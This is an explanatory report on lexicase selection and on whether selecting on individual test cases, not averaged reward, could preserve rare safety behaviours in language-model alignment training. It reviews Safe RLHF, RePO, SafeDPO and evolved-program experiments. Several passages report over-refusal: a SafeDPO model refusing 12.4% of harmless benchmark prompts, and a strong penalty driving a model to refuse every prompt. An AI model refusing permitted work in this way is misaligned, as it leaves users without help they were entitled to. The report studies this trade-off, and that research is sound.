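# Selecting on individual test cases instead of averaged reward in alignment training

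## How lexicase selection works, and how it differs from averaging

Lexicase selection is a procedure from evolutionary computation, which develops programs and other designs by repeated selection and random change. It picks the designs to develop further by comparing their results on one test at a time, in random order. Most other selection procedures first combine all the test results into one number, usually the mean. *A Comprehensive Survey on Lexicase Selection* (Geiger, Schweim and colleagues, 2026) counts 299 papers from 2012 to 2025 that use or analyse the procedure, most of them about evolving computer programs or fitting formulas to data.

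Lexicase selection is relevant to AI safety because alignment training, the stage in which developers shape a language model's behaviour toward what people want, mostly relies on average scores. A model's average can rise while the model loses a behaviour that matters on very few prompts, such as recognising an emergency that a user mentions only in passing. In this report, a case is any test with its own score, and a rare safety case is one that tests a safety behaviour few situations require. Selecting on individual cases might preserve such behaviours, but most of the evidence comes from systems much simpler than language models.

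### Training on averaged reward

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual training pipeline. Developers first train a language model to imitate good responses written by people. Then people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses by how much people would like them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The target of that stage is

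$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt drawn from the distribution $\rho$, $y$ is a response by the model $\pi$, and $r$ is the reward. The term with $\tau$ penalizes drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model at the start of this stage. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives a simpler version that maximizes the sum of expected rewards over all prompts in the training set. In practice, as *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes it, the training software repeatedly samples several responses to each prompt, gets a reward for each one, and updates the model.

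A target that merges many cases into one number like this is an averaged objective. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and one prompt in 1,000 is a safety case. If a model loses the safety behaviour completely, its average reward falls by 0.001. An average gain of about 0.001 on the other 999 prompts offsets that loss, so the objective does not penalize the change. The drift penalty does little to help because it is also an average over prompts. Developers also use averaging earlier, when they fit the reward model by maximizing a mean over all the comparisons that people made.

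### Populations and tournaments

Reinforcement learning of this kind adjusts a single model. Evolutionary methods instead keep a population of many candidates, which may be programs, models, reward functions or prompts. Each round starts by scoring every candidate on every case. A selection procedure then picks parents, and random variation turns these parents into new candidates, which form the next population. Mutation replaces small pieces of a parent at random, while recombination combines pieces of two parents.

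Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014), in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, ran such rounds on populations of 1,000 to 5,000 programs. One of their variation operators builds a child by copying elements from two parent programs, switching between them at random points. Because this kind of variation is random, only selection favors better programs. If no program with a useful ability becomes a parent, the ability is lost until chance rebuilds it.

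Tournament selection, the standard way to pick parents, draws a few candidates at random, adds up each one's errors over all the cases and makes the one with the lowest total a parent. It repeats this until it has enough parents. Larger tournaments are stricter because a candidate with a poor total almost always meets a better one.

Helmuth and colleagues object that this procedure will rarely pick a candidate with superb results on most cases and terrible results on a few if the population also contains candidates that are mediocre on all of them. They also point out that errors can differ in scale between cases. In one of their tasks, evolving a program to compute the factorials of 1 to 10, the right answers run from 1 to 3,628,800, so an error on the largest input can outweigh all the other errors in the total. They tried three ways of rescaling the errors for tournament selection. Lexicase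 selection needed no rescaling because it compares candidates on only one case at a time.

### The lexicase procedure

The computer scientist Lee Spector proposed lexicase selection in *Assessment of Problem Modality by Differential Performance of Lexicase Selection* (2012) for what he called modal problems, in which a program must do qualitatively different things in different circumstances. His example was a geometry calculator that has to compute perimeters, areas and volumes. A half-finished calculator that gets every volume right and everything else wrong has a low average score, but it contains a part that the finished program needs.

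To pick one parent, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Put the whole population into a pool.
2. Shuffle all the cases into a random order.
3. Take the first case in that order. Keep the candidates with the best score on it among those still in the pool, and drop the rest.
4. If one candidate remains, it becomes the parent. If several remain, discard the case, move to the next one and filter again.
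5. If the cases run out while several candidates remain, pick one of these at random.

To select the next parent, the algorithm starts again with the full population and reshuffles the test cases, so a case that came last for one parent may come first for the next.

A candidate is elite on a case if it has the best score on that case among the candidates still in the pool, though the best score may be a bad one. If every candidate in the pool fails a safety case, or every candidate passes it, they all tie and the case removes none of them. Lexicase selection can therefore preserve a behaviour that some candidate already shows, but it cannot select for a behaviour that none of them shows, at least when the case is pass or fail.

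### Four cases, three candidates

Take three ordinary cases and, as case 4, a rare safety case. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0.

| Candidate | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 (safety) | Average | Chance under lexicase selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 3/4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/4 |

If the candidate with the highest average is always selected, A wins every time. A two-candidate tournament draws twice at random, possibly picking the same candidate both times, and selects the one with the higher average. A becomes the parent unless both draws land on B or C, so its chance is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. B's chance is 3/9, and C's is 1/9 because it wins only if it is drawn twice.

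Under lexicase selection each case has a chance of 1/4 of coming first.

- Case 4 comes first. Only C passes, so A and B drop out and C becomes the parent at once.
- Case 3 comes first. Only A passes, and A becomes the parent.
- Case 1 comes first. C drops out, while A and B stay. Of the cases still to come, case 2 changes nothing because both pass it, and case 4 changes nothing because both fail it. Case 3 removes B whenever it turns up. A becomes the parent.
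- Case 2 comes first. The same happens, with case 1 in the place of case 2.

Of the 24 possible orders, 18 end in A and 6 end in C.

La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017), in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and ϵ-lexicase selection*, put this reasoning into a recursive formula. Let $N$ be the candidates in the pool and $T$ the cases still to come. Let $K_n$ be the cases in $T$ on which candidate $n$ is elite, and $N_k$ the candidates in the pool that are elite on case $k$. Then the probability of selecting $n$ is

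$$P(n \mid N, T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |N| = 1 \\[2pt] 1/|N| & \text{if } |T| = 0 \\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{|T|} \displaystyle\sum_{k \in K_n} P\big(n \mid N_k,\; T \setminus \{k\}\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The top line covers a pool of one, and the middle line covers the random pick after the cases run out. The bottom line goes through the cases that could come next and counts those that $n$ would survive. For C there is one such case, and it leaves C alone in the pool, so the result is 1/4 × 1. For A there are three. Case 3 leaves A alone, while cases 1 and 2 each leave A with B, and A is then certain to win. The sum is 1/4 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 3/4. B also survives cases 1 and 2, but its chance of winning from there is 0 both times. The calculation is easy by hand for three candidates, but not in general. *Calculating lexicase selection probabilities is NP-Hard* (Dolson, 2023)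 proves that the exact calculation belongs to a class of problems that very probably have no fast solution.

B is never selected, even though its average is twice C's, because A passes every case that B passes and case 3 as well. Whatever the order of the cases, A stays in the pool at least as long as B, and case 3 eliminates B if no earlier case has. C does poorly on nearly every case but passes one that no other candidate passes. Candidates like C, elite on a few cases but poor on average, are called specialists, and experiments with evolved programs suggest that they matter a good deal to the method's success.

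No fixed weight on the safety case puts both A and C on top of the average, except in an exact tie. If the ordinary cases count 1 each and case 4 counts $w$, A scores 3 and C scores $w$. A wins when $w$ is below 3, and C, which fails every ordinary case, wins when $w$ is above 3. Implicit fitness sharing, which Helmuth and colleagues used as one of their comparisons, divides the credit for each case among the candidates that pass it. It gives A a score of 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2, and B and C a score of 1 each, so C now ties with B, but A still beats both. In lexicase selection the priorities change with every parent, so A and C can both have descendants.

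Suppose variation later produces a candidate D that passes cases 1 and 4. D wins whenever case 4 comes first, because C and D both survive it and case 1 later removes C. D also wins when case 1 comes first and case 4 second. The chances of being selected are now 2/3 for A, 1/3 for D and 0 for C. The specialist C is no longer selected, but D, a better candidate, keeps its safety behaviour. If a later candidate passes all four cases, it wins every selection.

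None of this makes a rare case common. C's chance was as high as 1/4 only because the example has four cases. With 1,000 cases, one of them the safety case, a specialist like C would be the parent about once in 1,000 selections, which is the same 0.1% that the case contributes to an average. The difference is that 0.1% of an average practically never decides anything, whereas one selection in 1,000 does happen, given enough selections. The chance that a particular case comes first at least once in a round with $s$ selections is

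$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{|T|}\right)^{s}$$

where $|T|$ is the number of cases. La Cava and colleagues work out that with 1,000 selections and 1,433 cases this comes to about one half. So a behaviour that depends on a single case among 1,433 could easily go a whole round without protection. (A case can also do its work from second or third place, if the right candidates are still in the pool, so the formula somewhat understates its influence.) Even in the toy example, a round with only three selections misses C with probability (3/4)³, or 42%. With twenty selections the figure is 0.3%.

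Population size also matters when test cases conflict, as when a candidate gets better at refusing dangerous requests but worse at answering harmless ones. *On the Robustness of Lexicase Selection to Contradictory Objectives* (Shahbandegan and Dolson, 2024) models such conflicts mathematically and finds lexicase selection surprisingly robust to them if the population is a suitable size.

Selecting a parent also doesn't guarantee that its child will keep the behaviour the parent was selected for, because the child is a randomly changed copy and the change may break that behaviour. Helmuth and colleagues say only that they hope specialists will pass on their strengths while improving elsewhere.

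### Which candidates can win at all

What happens to B follows from a general result. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every case and strictly better on at least one. A candidate that no other dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto-optimal candidates together make up the Pareto front. La Cava and colleagues proved that lexicase selection picks only candidates from this front. If A dominates B, then A survives every case that B survives, so B can't be the only candidate left before the case on which A is strictly better comes up, and that case eliminates B.

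Selection chances and Pareto optimality both depend on which candidates are in the population. Removing A raises B's chance from 0 to 2/3, because only C remains as a rival. A Pareto-optimal candidate may be quite poor by any outside standard.

The theorem also shows that a parent must have the best score in the whole population on at least one case, because it has to survive the first case, when the pool is still the entire population. La Cava and colleagues call such candidates the boundaries of the Pareto front. With two cases, the front can be drawn as a curve from the candidate that is best on one case to the candidate that is best on the other. Lexicase selection can select only the candidates at the two ends, even though those in between are also Pareto-optimal.

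This matters less than it seems to when cases are pass-or-fail, because every Pareto-optimal candidate then has some chance of selection. If the cases such a candidate passes come first in the order, only candidates that pass all of them survive. No survivor can pass any additional case, because it would then dominate the Pareto-optimal candidate.

With graded scores, lexicase selection can give no chance to a candidate that does well on average. Geiger and colleagues give an example with five candidates and four cases. One candidate has errors of 0, 1, 3 and 3. Its average error of 1.75 ties for the lowest of the five, and no other candidate dominates it. Yet its chance of selection is 0, because it shares the best score on the first case with three others, and on each remaining case one of those three does better. Being undominated is therefore necessary for selection but not sufficient.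 The candidate with errors of 2, 5, 5 and 1 has by far the worst average, 3.25, but its chance is 1/4 because it alone is best on the last case.

La Cava and colleagues give a starker example in which nine candidates have different errors on five cases but the same average error of 2.26. A tournament picks each candidate with equal probability. Lexicase selection only ever picks four of them, and a candidate with an error of 0.1 on a case where the best has 0.0 gets no credit for that case. A variant called epsilon-lexicase selection also keeps candidates whose errors are close to the best.

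Lexicase selection can pass over solid all-rounders. That might well be a flaw when choosing a model to release, since a developer could want one that is second best at everything, but lexicase selection only chooses parents, and the final candidate is chosen in a separate step. In the experiments of La Cava and colleagues, that step used an average, keeping the program with the lowest mean squared error. Ending the search that way in the four-case example would select A and lose the safety behaviour. Helmuth, Spector and Matheson had a different kind of task in mind, which they call an uncompromising problem. A solution to such a problem must do as well on every case as any program can, so a good result on one case never excuses a poor one on another. The search ends only when a single candidate meets that standard on all the cases.

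### The principle of particularity

In a talk, Spector (2022) argued against aggregating objectives at all. In *Particularity*, Spector, Ding and Boldi (2023) turned this into a design principle for adaptive systems, that each challenge, and each combination of challenges, should guide the system as independently as possible, without averaging over them. They summarize it as "honor all the things, and all the combinations of all the things." They say averaging became so common partly because the widely used optimization methods could only work with a single number. They also point to biology, where an organism's reproduction depends on the dangers it meets, not on its average performance across dangers it might have met. They concede that natural selection does not always favour specialists.

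They argue that lexicase selection improves problem solving, citing better results in evolved programs, circuit designs and image classifiers. They don't discuss AI safety, so their argument may not fully carry over to safety training. In problem solving, a specialist is useful as a stepping stone and can be discarded once a full solution exists, whereas safety training aims to keep the rare behaviour itself. The two aims coincide if the search ends with a candidate that passes every case, but they can diverge if it ends with a compromise.

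Spector and colleagues note that in ordinary machine learning, a training example with a large influence affects the one model being trained. In the population that lexicase selection draws from, that example can affect one approach among many, while different examples influence the others. The researchers leave open how much of the benefit would remain without a population. This gap matters for alignment training because the usual pipeline trains one language model at a time, and a population of large ones would be very expensive.

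## Language models that were safe on average but not on every prompt

A language model can lose a rare behaviour without a visible drop in its average score. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested two small models to see whether trained models are safe on average but unsafe on many individual prompts.

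They started from Safe RLHF, a 2023 variant of the usual training pipeline. It collects human preferences about helpfulness and about harm separately, and trains a model on each. The reward model scores how helpful a response is, and a second model, the cost model, scores how harmful it is. A response $y$ to a prompt $x$ counts as safe if its cost $C(x,y)$ is zero or less. Developers then train the language model $\pi$ for the highest reward it can get while its average cost stays at or below a threshold, here zero:

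$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le 0$$

Peng and colleagues call this the expected safety constraint. Their stricter alternative, the critical safety constraint, applies to each response separately:

$$C(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ that } \pi \text{ gives to it}$$

Any model that meets the second constraint also meets the first, but the reverse doesn't hold. In their example with two prompts, one response has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the expected constraint even though one response is unsafe. They call this effect safety compensation, because the very safe response offsets the unsafe one in the average.

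To test whether a model can be safe on average but not on every prompt, Peng and colleagues chose sets of training prompts on which the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B initially either met or violated the average constraint. On one set, its average cost was already below zero, which met the constraint, yet nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF therefore put little pressure on the model to change, and at the end of training about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe. With the method Peng and colleagues propose, only a few were. They ran the training five times with different random seeds, so a lucky run is an unlikely explanation.

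### The rectified penalty

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization or RePO, replaces the cost with $\max(C, 0)$. Safe responses all count as zero, however safe they are, and unsafe ones keep their cost. The training target becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[ r(x,y) - \lambda \max\big(C(x,y),\, 0\big) \Big]$$

together with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the two-prompt example the rectified costs are 0 and 5, and their average is 2.5. Since a rectified cost can't be negative, the average reaches zero only when every response is safe. Peng and colleagues prove that the target is equivalent to the critical constraint if the penalty weight $\lambda$ can grow without limit.

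In each training step, the algorithm samples responses to a batch of prompts and splits them by their cost. It uses the safe responses only to improve helpfulness, and the unsafe ones to lower the cost as well, with a strength that depends on $\lambda$. It then raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch's average rectified cost. $\lambda$ never falls, but Peng and colleagues cap it because it becomes hard to control if it grows too fast.

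RePO still averages across responses, so one unsafe response among 1,000 adds only a thousandth of its penalty to the average. The method only removes the credit for safe responses. Unlike lexicase selection, it doesn't need a population of candidates.

The main comparison used Alpaca-7B and the smaller Llama3.2-3B, both of which initially violated even the average constraint. The comparison included Safe RLHF and SACPO, a method from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) that trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other.

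| Model | Training | Average cost | Unsafe (cost model) | Unsafe (GPT-4o) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% | −1.20 |
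| | SACPO | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% | +0.16 |

RePO left the fewest unsafe responses on both models, according to both judges, and didn't reduce the helpfulness score. Llama3.2-3B under Safe RLHF is another case of compensation. Its average cost was far below zero, but almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe.

The cost model's figures probably overstate RePO's safety, since the same model guided its training. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged responses to 518 prompts, most of them from other datasets, and found roughly 30% of RePO's responses unsafe. Although RePO aims for safety on every prompt, it did much worse on 100 prompts about everyday physical dangers, such as one asking for a reason to hold soda in one's mouth for an hour to remove plaque. About half of its responses to these prompts were unsafe for either model.

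The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't seem to isolate the effect of the rectified penalty, although Peng and colleagues also treat it as if it does. For Alpaca-7B, they used a public Safe RLHF model instead of training their own. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained RePO with a learning rate 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF. RePO also ended with a lower average cost in both comparisons, so some of its advantage may come from stronger pressure toward safety in general. The experiment with the model that already met the average constraint is better evidence for compensation.

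### What later work confirms and disputes

Peng and colleagues presented their work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) have since found the same gap between average safety and the safety of individual responses. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, they fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on ordinary instructions and scored its responses with their own cost model. The average cost was near zero, but only 55% of the responses were safe.

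Their next result weakens the case for a per-prompt constraint, because a stricter limit on the average cost produced most of the improvement in safety. When they trained the model with plain Safe RLHF but set the threshold for the average cost at −10 instead of 0, 93% of its responses were safe. Their own methods, which use the whole distribution of costs, reached between 88% and 97%.

Tightening the threshold probably does not fix rare failures. If 999 responses have a cost of −10.02 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −10.005, which still meets the strict threshold. A stricter threshold forces a model to improve when half of its responses are unsafe, but it hardly affects a failure on one prompt in 1,000.

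More certainty about the average doesn't prevent this either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that holds back part of the data for a final safety test and returns the trained model only if a statistical upper bound on its mean cost is low enough. Given enough test data, a model with a cost of −10 on half the prompts and 5 on the other half would pass.

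Enforcing safety on every response can also make a model refuse more harmless prompts. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a model directly on pairs of responses. If people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, the method swaps them so that the safe one counts as preferred, and if both are unsafe it discards the pair. In theory, the best model under this objective never gives an unsafe response. On XSTest, a benchmark with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that often look harmful, the SafeDPO model gave no unsafe answers, while a Safe RLHF model gave unsafe answers to 15.5% of the harmful prompts. But the SafeDPO model wholly or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF.

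Human judges saw much less of a difference. When five annotators rated responses to 100 questions, SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and Safe RLHF scored 0.932. Both scored about 0.50 for helpfulness, far below the 0.868 that the model scored before safety training. That drop is a reason to distrust automated scores that show no loss of helpfulness from safety training, including those for RePO.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, reject per-response enforcement because they argue it would require controlling the worst possible response, which makes training "brittle". Their method also uses a rectified penalty, but it rectifies the average cost, $\max(\mathbb{E}[C], 0)$, while RePO averages the rectified costs, $\mathbb{E}[\max(C, 0)]$. For costs of −10 and 5, the first is 0 and the second is 2.5. Their objection is strong against the exact constraint, and Peng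 and colleagues themselves say that finding a model that meets it is extremely hard, if not impossible. The objection is weaker against RePO, which penalizes the average violation and never searches for the worst one.

Pandit and colleagues' criticism of cost models is harder to answer. Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from labels (safe or unsafe) and partly from comparisons between responses. Five responses to a prompt give five labels but ten comparisons, and the comparisons can push a harmless response into the unsafe range just because the others were safer. They give the example of a response telling a novelist to call a locksmith, which the Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe. Averaging cancels out some of these errors, but a per-prompt constraint enforces every one, which would lead to needless refusals.

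Recent evaluations suggest that the gap between average and per-prompt safety extends well beyond Safe RLHF. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 safety prompts, first with 5 responses per prompt and then with 150. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. An automated judge labelled the responses and agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the average was clearly a poor guide to how many prompts could produce an unsafe response.

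Failures also cluster. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of model-prompt pairs had no failure in three tries, and a small subset accounted for most of the failures. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on medical questions. Each of the 15 riskiest questions caused a high-risk error in more than half of the models, and all 34 got the riskiest one wrong. If these models were the population, lexicase selection with pass-or-fail scores could not use that question to choose among them, because they all fail it.

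### Averages over prompts, criteria and annotators

Safety compensation happens when a good result on one prompt offsets a bad result on another. A training pipeline also averages in two other places, where a constraint on every prompt would not help.

Many developers now score a response against a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as the fraction of criteria that the response meets. If one of ten criteria is about safety, a response that fails only that criterion scores 0.9. A safe response that misses two criteria about style scores 0.8, so training favours the unsafe response. Selecting on whole prompts would not prevent this, because the averaging happens within the score for each prompt. A developer would have to treat each criterion as a separate test case.

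Developers average over annotators even earlier, when they fit the reward and cost models to pooled comparisons from many people. If nine annotators prefer one response and the tenth prefers the other because of a danger the rest missed, the fitted model ranks the majority's choice higher. Every later stage uses that ranking, and no selection on the scores can recover the tenth annotator's reason.

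### When an average loses a rare case

Whether training on an average neglects rare cases depends on what it averages. The first stage of the pipeline, in which the model imitates good responses, uses a log loss. If the model gives the right response to a case with probability $p$, the loss on that case is $-\log p$. If we write $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a number that training adjusts, the slope of the loss with respect to $z$ has size $1-p$. This size measures how strongly the case influences training, so a case the model has already learned has almost no influence.

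Take 999 common cases and one rare case that the model gets right only 1% of the time.

| Probability of the right response on each common case | Combined pull of the 999 common cases | Pull of the rare case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 499.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.9999 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

At first, the common cases have nearly all of the influence on training. Once the model has learned them almost perfectly, the rare case has as much influence as all the others combined, and later ten times as much. The model will therefore still learn the rare case, only late, if it has the capacity and nothing works against it.

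Reinforcement learning doesn't offer the same protection, because it pulls less strongly toward the right response when that response is unlikely. If the right response earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected reward is $p$, and its slope is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.01$ the slope is 0.0099, a hundredth of the slope under the log loss.

Common harmless prompts can outweigh a rare harmful one in training. Suppose the model can't tell one harmful prompt from 999 harmless ones, so it answers all 1,000 with the same probability $q$. It should refuse the harmful prompt and answer the rest. The log loss, $-999 \log q - \log(1-q)$, is lowest at $q = 0.999$, so the model has only a 0.1% chance of refusing the harmful prompt, however long it trains. If it instead gets a reward of 1 for each correct decision, the expected total is $999q + (1-q)$, which is highest when the model answers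 every prompt.

A rectified penalty can reverse this outcome but can't resolve the conflict. Suppose each harmless answer earns a reward of 1, the harmful answer has a harm score of 5, and refusals earn nothing. Refusing scores higher once $5\lambda$ exceeds 999, which requires a $\lambda$ of about 200, and the model then refuses all 1,000 prompts. Real models can tell many such prompts apart, but the needless refusals that Kim and colleagues found suggest that a milder form of this conflict is common. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) also describes safety training that doesn't damage general abilities as an unsolved problem. Normalizing each reward or giving more weight to the worst-served group of prompts changes how rewards and penalties balance, but a model that can't distinguish the prompts still has to treat them alike.

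A model with too little capacity or training time may fail to learn a rarely needed safety rule. Suppose a model needs eleven rules but can hold only ten. Ten of the rules each cover 9.99% of prompts, and the safety rule covers the remaining 0.1%. Keeping the ten common rules gives the right response on 99.9% of prompts. Replacing one of them with the safety rule lowers this to 90.01%, so leaving out the safety rule gives a much higher average.

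Limited training time can have a similar effect even when the model has ample capacity. Suppose the 999 common cases share one adjustable number $z$ and the rare case has its own, with both starting at a 1% chance of the right response. With a step size of 1 and a loss averaged over all 1,000 cases, the common cases reach 50% after about 6 steps and the rare case after about 5,600. If training stops after 1,000 steps, the chance of the right response is 99.9% on the common cases but still below 3% on the rare one. In real models, training on one case also affects others, which can make the delay much shorter or, when the cases conflict, much longer.

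Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a response that the model produces. If the right response has probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in $N$ samples is $(1-p)^N$, the same formula that Broadwater and Broadwater use for failures that a test doesn't catch. With $p = 0.001$ and the two samples per prompt that Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues used, this chance is 99.8%. With 80 samples, it is 92%. As long as every sampled response to a prompt earns the same zero reward, the reward provides no signal for improving the model on that prompt.

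Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the starting model has at least some minimum probability of responding safely to every prompt. They consider the assumption mild because the model can always refuse. That seems right for harmful requests, but when a user mentions a medical emergency in passing, the safe behaviour is to notice it and say so, and a refusal would also be a failure. Imitation training avoids the difficulty if someone has written a good response for the prompt, because the model doesn't have to find one by chance.

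The same formula applies to penalties for unsafe responses. If a model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, five samples have a 95% chance of containing no failure, in which case RePO applies no penalty. Broadwater and Broadwater found 4,923 prompts with no unsafe response in the first five samples, and 790 of them produced one in 150 later samples.

Some prompts never come up in training. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A set of a million prompts has about a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. Lexicase selection doesn't help with missing prompts any more than averaging does, because it can only filter candidates on cases in the training set.

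## Evolved programs: what was gained by keeping specialists

Researchers have tested lexicase selection more often on small evolved programs than on anything else. Most of the main experiments date from 2012 to 2020, and their tasks are small by current standards. Many can be solved in fewer than 20 instructions, while language models now write far harder software. The results are still useful evidence about selection because an evolved program counts as a success only if it passes every test. The success rate therefore measures how often a search that keeps rare abilities produces one program that has them all.

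### The calculator problem

The geometry calculator that Spector described in 2012 was only an illustration. In the experiment itself, Spector evolved formulas to match three target curves. The simplest was $x^2+x+1$ everywhere, and the hardest had three pieces:

$$y = \begin{cases} x^2+x+1 & \text{if } x < -5 \\ 7x & \text{if } -5 \le x < 5 \\ 3x^2-3 & \text{if } x \ge 5 \end{cases}$$

Spector's posted code, *Genetic programming with lexicase selection for modal problems* (2012), evolves 1,000 formulas at a time and scores each on the 30 whole numbers from −15 to 14. On the three-piece target, a formula that always returns 0 has a total error of 4,190, but only 175 of that comes from the middle piece, which covers a third of the cases. Getting the middle piece right therefore improves the total very little, so the total can hide whether a formula does this.

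Spector concluded only that lexicase selection "appears to help". He proposed measuring how modal a problem is by how much lexicase selection raises the success rate, and asked on a slide whether that definition was circular. Using the definition as evidence that lexicase selection suits modal problems would be circular.

Spector's 2013 talk, *The calculator problem and the evolutionary synthesis of arbitrary software*, used a pocket calculator as its example. The program receives a series of key presses and must return a number and an error flag. The talk listed seven groups of tests, from single digits to chains such as three plus nine minus five. The program should set the flag only in the group that tests division by zero. That group resembles a set of rare safety cases, because a program that never sets the flag loses nothing on the other six.

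Spector said ordinary evolution failed "miserably" on this problem. After he changed both the selection method and the way parents produce children, evolution succeeded on some fairly large sets of tests, but the evolved calculators did not generalize beyond those tests. Because he changed both, the result does not show how much lexicase selection contributed.

### Success rates against averaged scores

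Helmuth and colleagues published a controlled comparison in 2014. They gave every selection method the same population size and the same maximum number of rounds, and they tried several tournament sizes. Besides the factorial task, they used three problems:

- In the finite-algebra problem, the program has to build an expression from one operation on the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The expression must return $x$ if $x$ and $y$ differ, and $z$ if they are equal.
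- The multiplier is a digital circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers.
- The word-count program reports the number of characters, words and lines in a short text. To count as a success, it also had to pass 550 tests that played no part in selection.

The table shows the share of successful runs. For tournament selection and implicit fitness sharing, it gives the result for the best tournament size.

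| Problem | Cases | Lexicase | Tournament | Fitness sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite algebra 1 | 27 | 99% | 7% | 73% |
| Finite algebra 2 | 27 | 100% | 26% | 88% |
| Three-bit multiplier | 64 | 100% | 0% | not run |
| Factorial | 10 | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Word count | 242 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is based on 100 runs, or 200 for word count. On the factorial problem, tournament selection succeeded in at most one of 100 runs, even after the errors were rescaled so that the largest inputs no longer dominated the total.

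The results for fitness sharing complicate the case against averaging. On the algebra problems, the method closed most of the gap even though it still gives each candidate a single score, so much of the benefit seems to come from giving rare successes more weight. It did not help at all on factorial or word count. Spector and colleagues suggest that fitness sharing falls short because it cannot reward a candidate for doing well on a combination of cases that few candidates handle well together.

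The size of the gap also depends on the settings. In an earlier draft of the comparison, which Spector showed in his 2013 talk, tournament selection succeeded in up to 43 of 100 runs on one algebra, compared with 94 for lexicase selection. The draft also included the caveat that some problems might be solvable only through parents that are mediocre on every case.

Lexicase selection took more computing time than tournament selection. In the worst case, its running time grows with the square of the population size, while tournament selection's grows linearly. A round of lexicase selection took about twice as long on the algebra problems. On the multiplier, with 5,000 candidates, a round took 464 seconds, compared with 71 for the slowest tournament setting. Both methods were given the same number of rounds, so lexicase selection used more computing time. More time might have helped tournament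 selection, though it solved the multiplier in none of 500 runs.

Many later experiments used a suite, published in 2015, of 29 exercises from introductory programming textbooks. The first experiments on the suite ran each method 100 times on each exercise. Lexicase selection solved 22 exercises at least once, while tournament selection and fitness sharing each solved 13. On an exercise called String Lengths Backwards, lexicase selection succeeded 66 times, fitness sharing 10 times and tournament selection 7 times. But fitness sharing did better on the exercise of finding the smallest of four numbers, with 98 successes to lexicase selection's 81.

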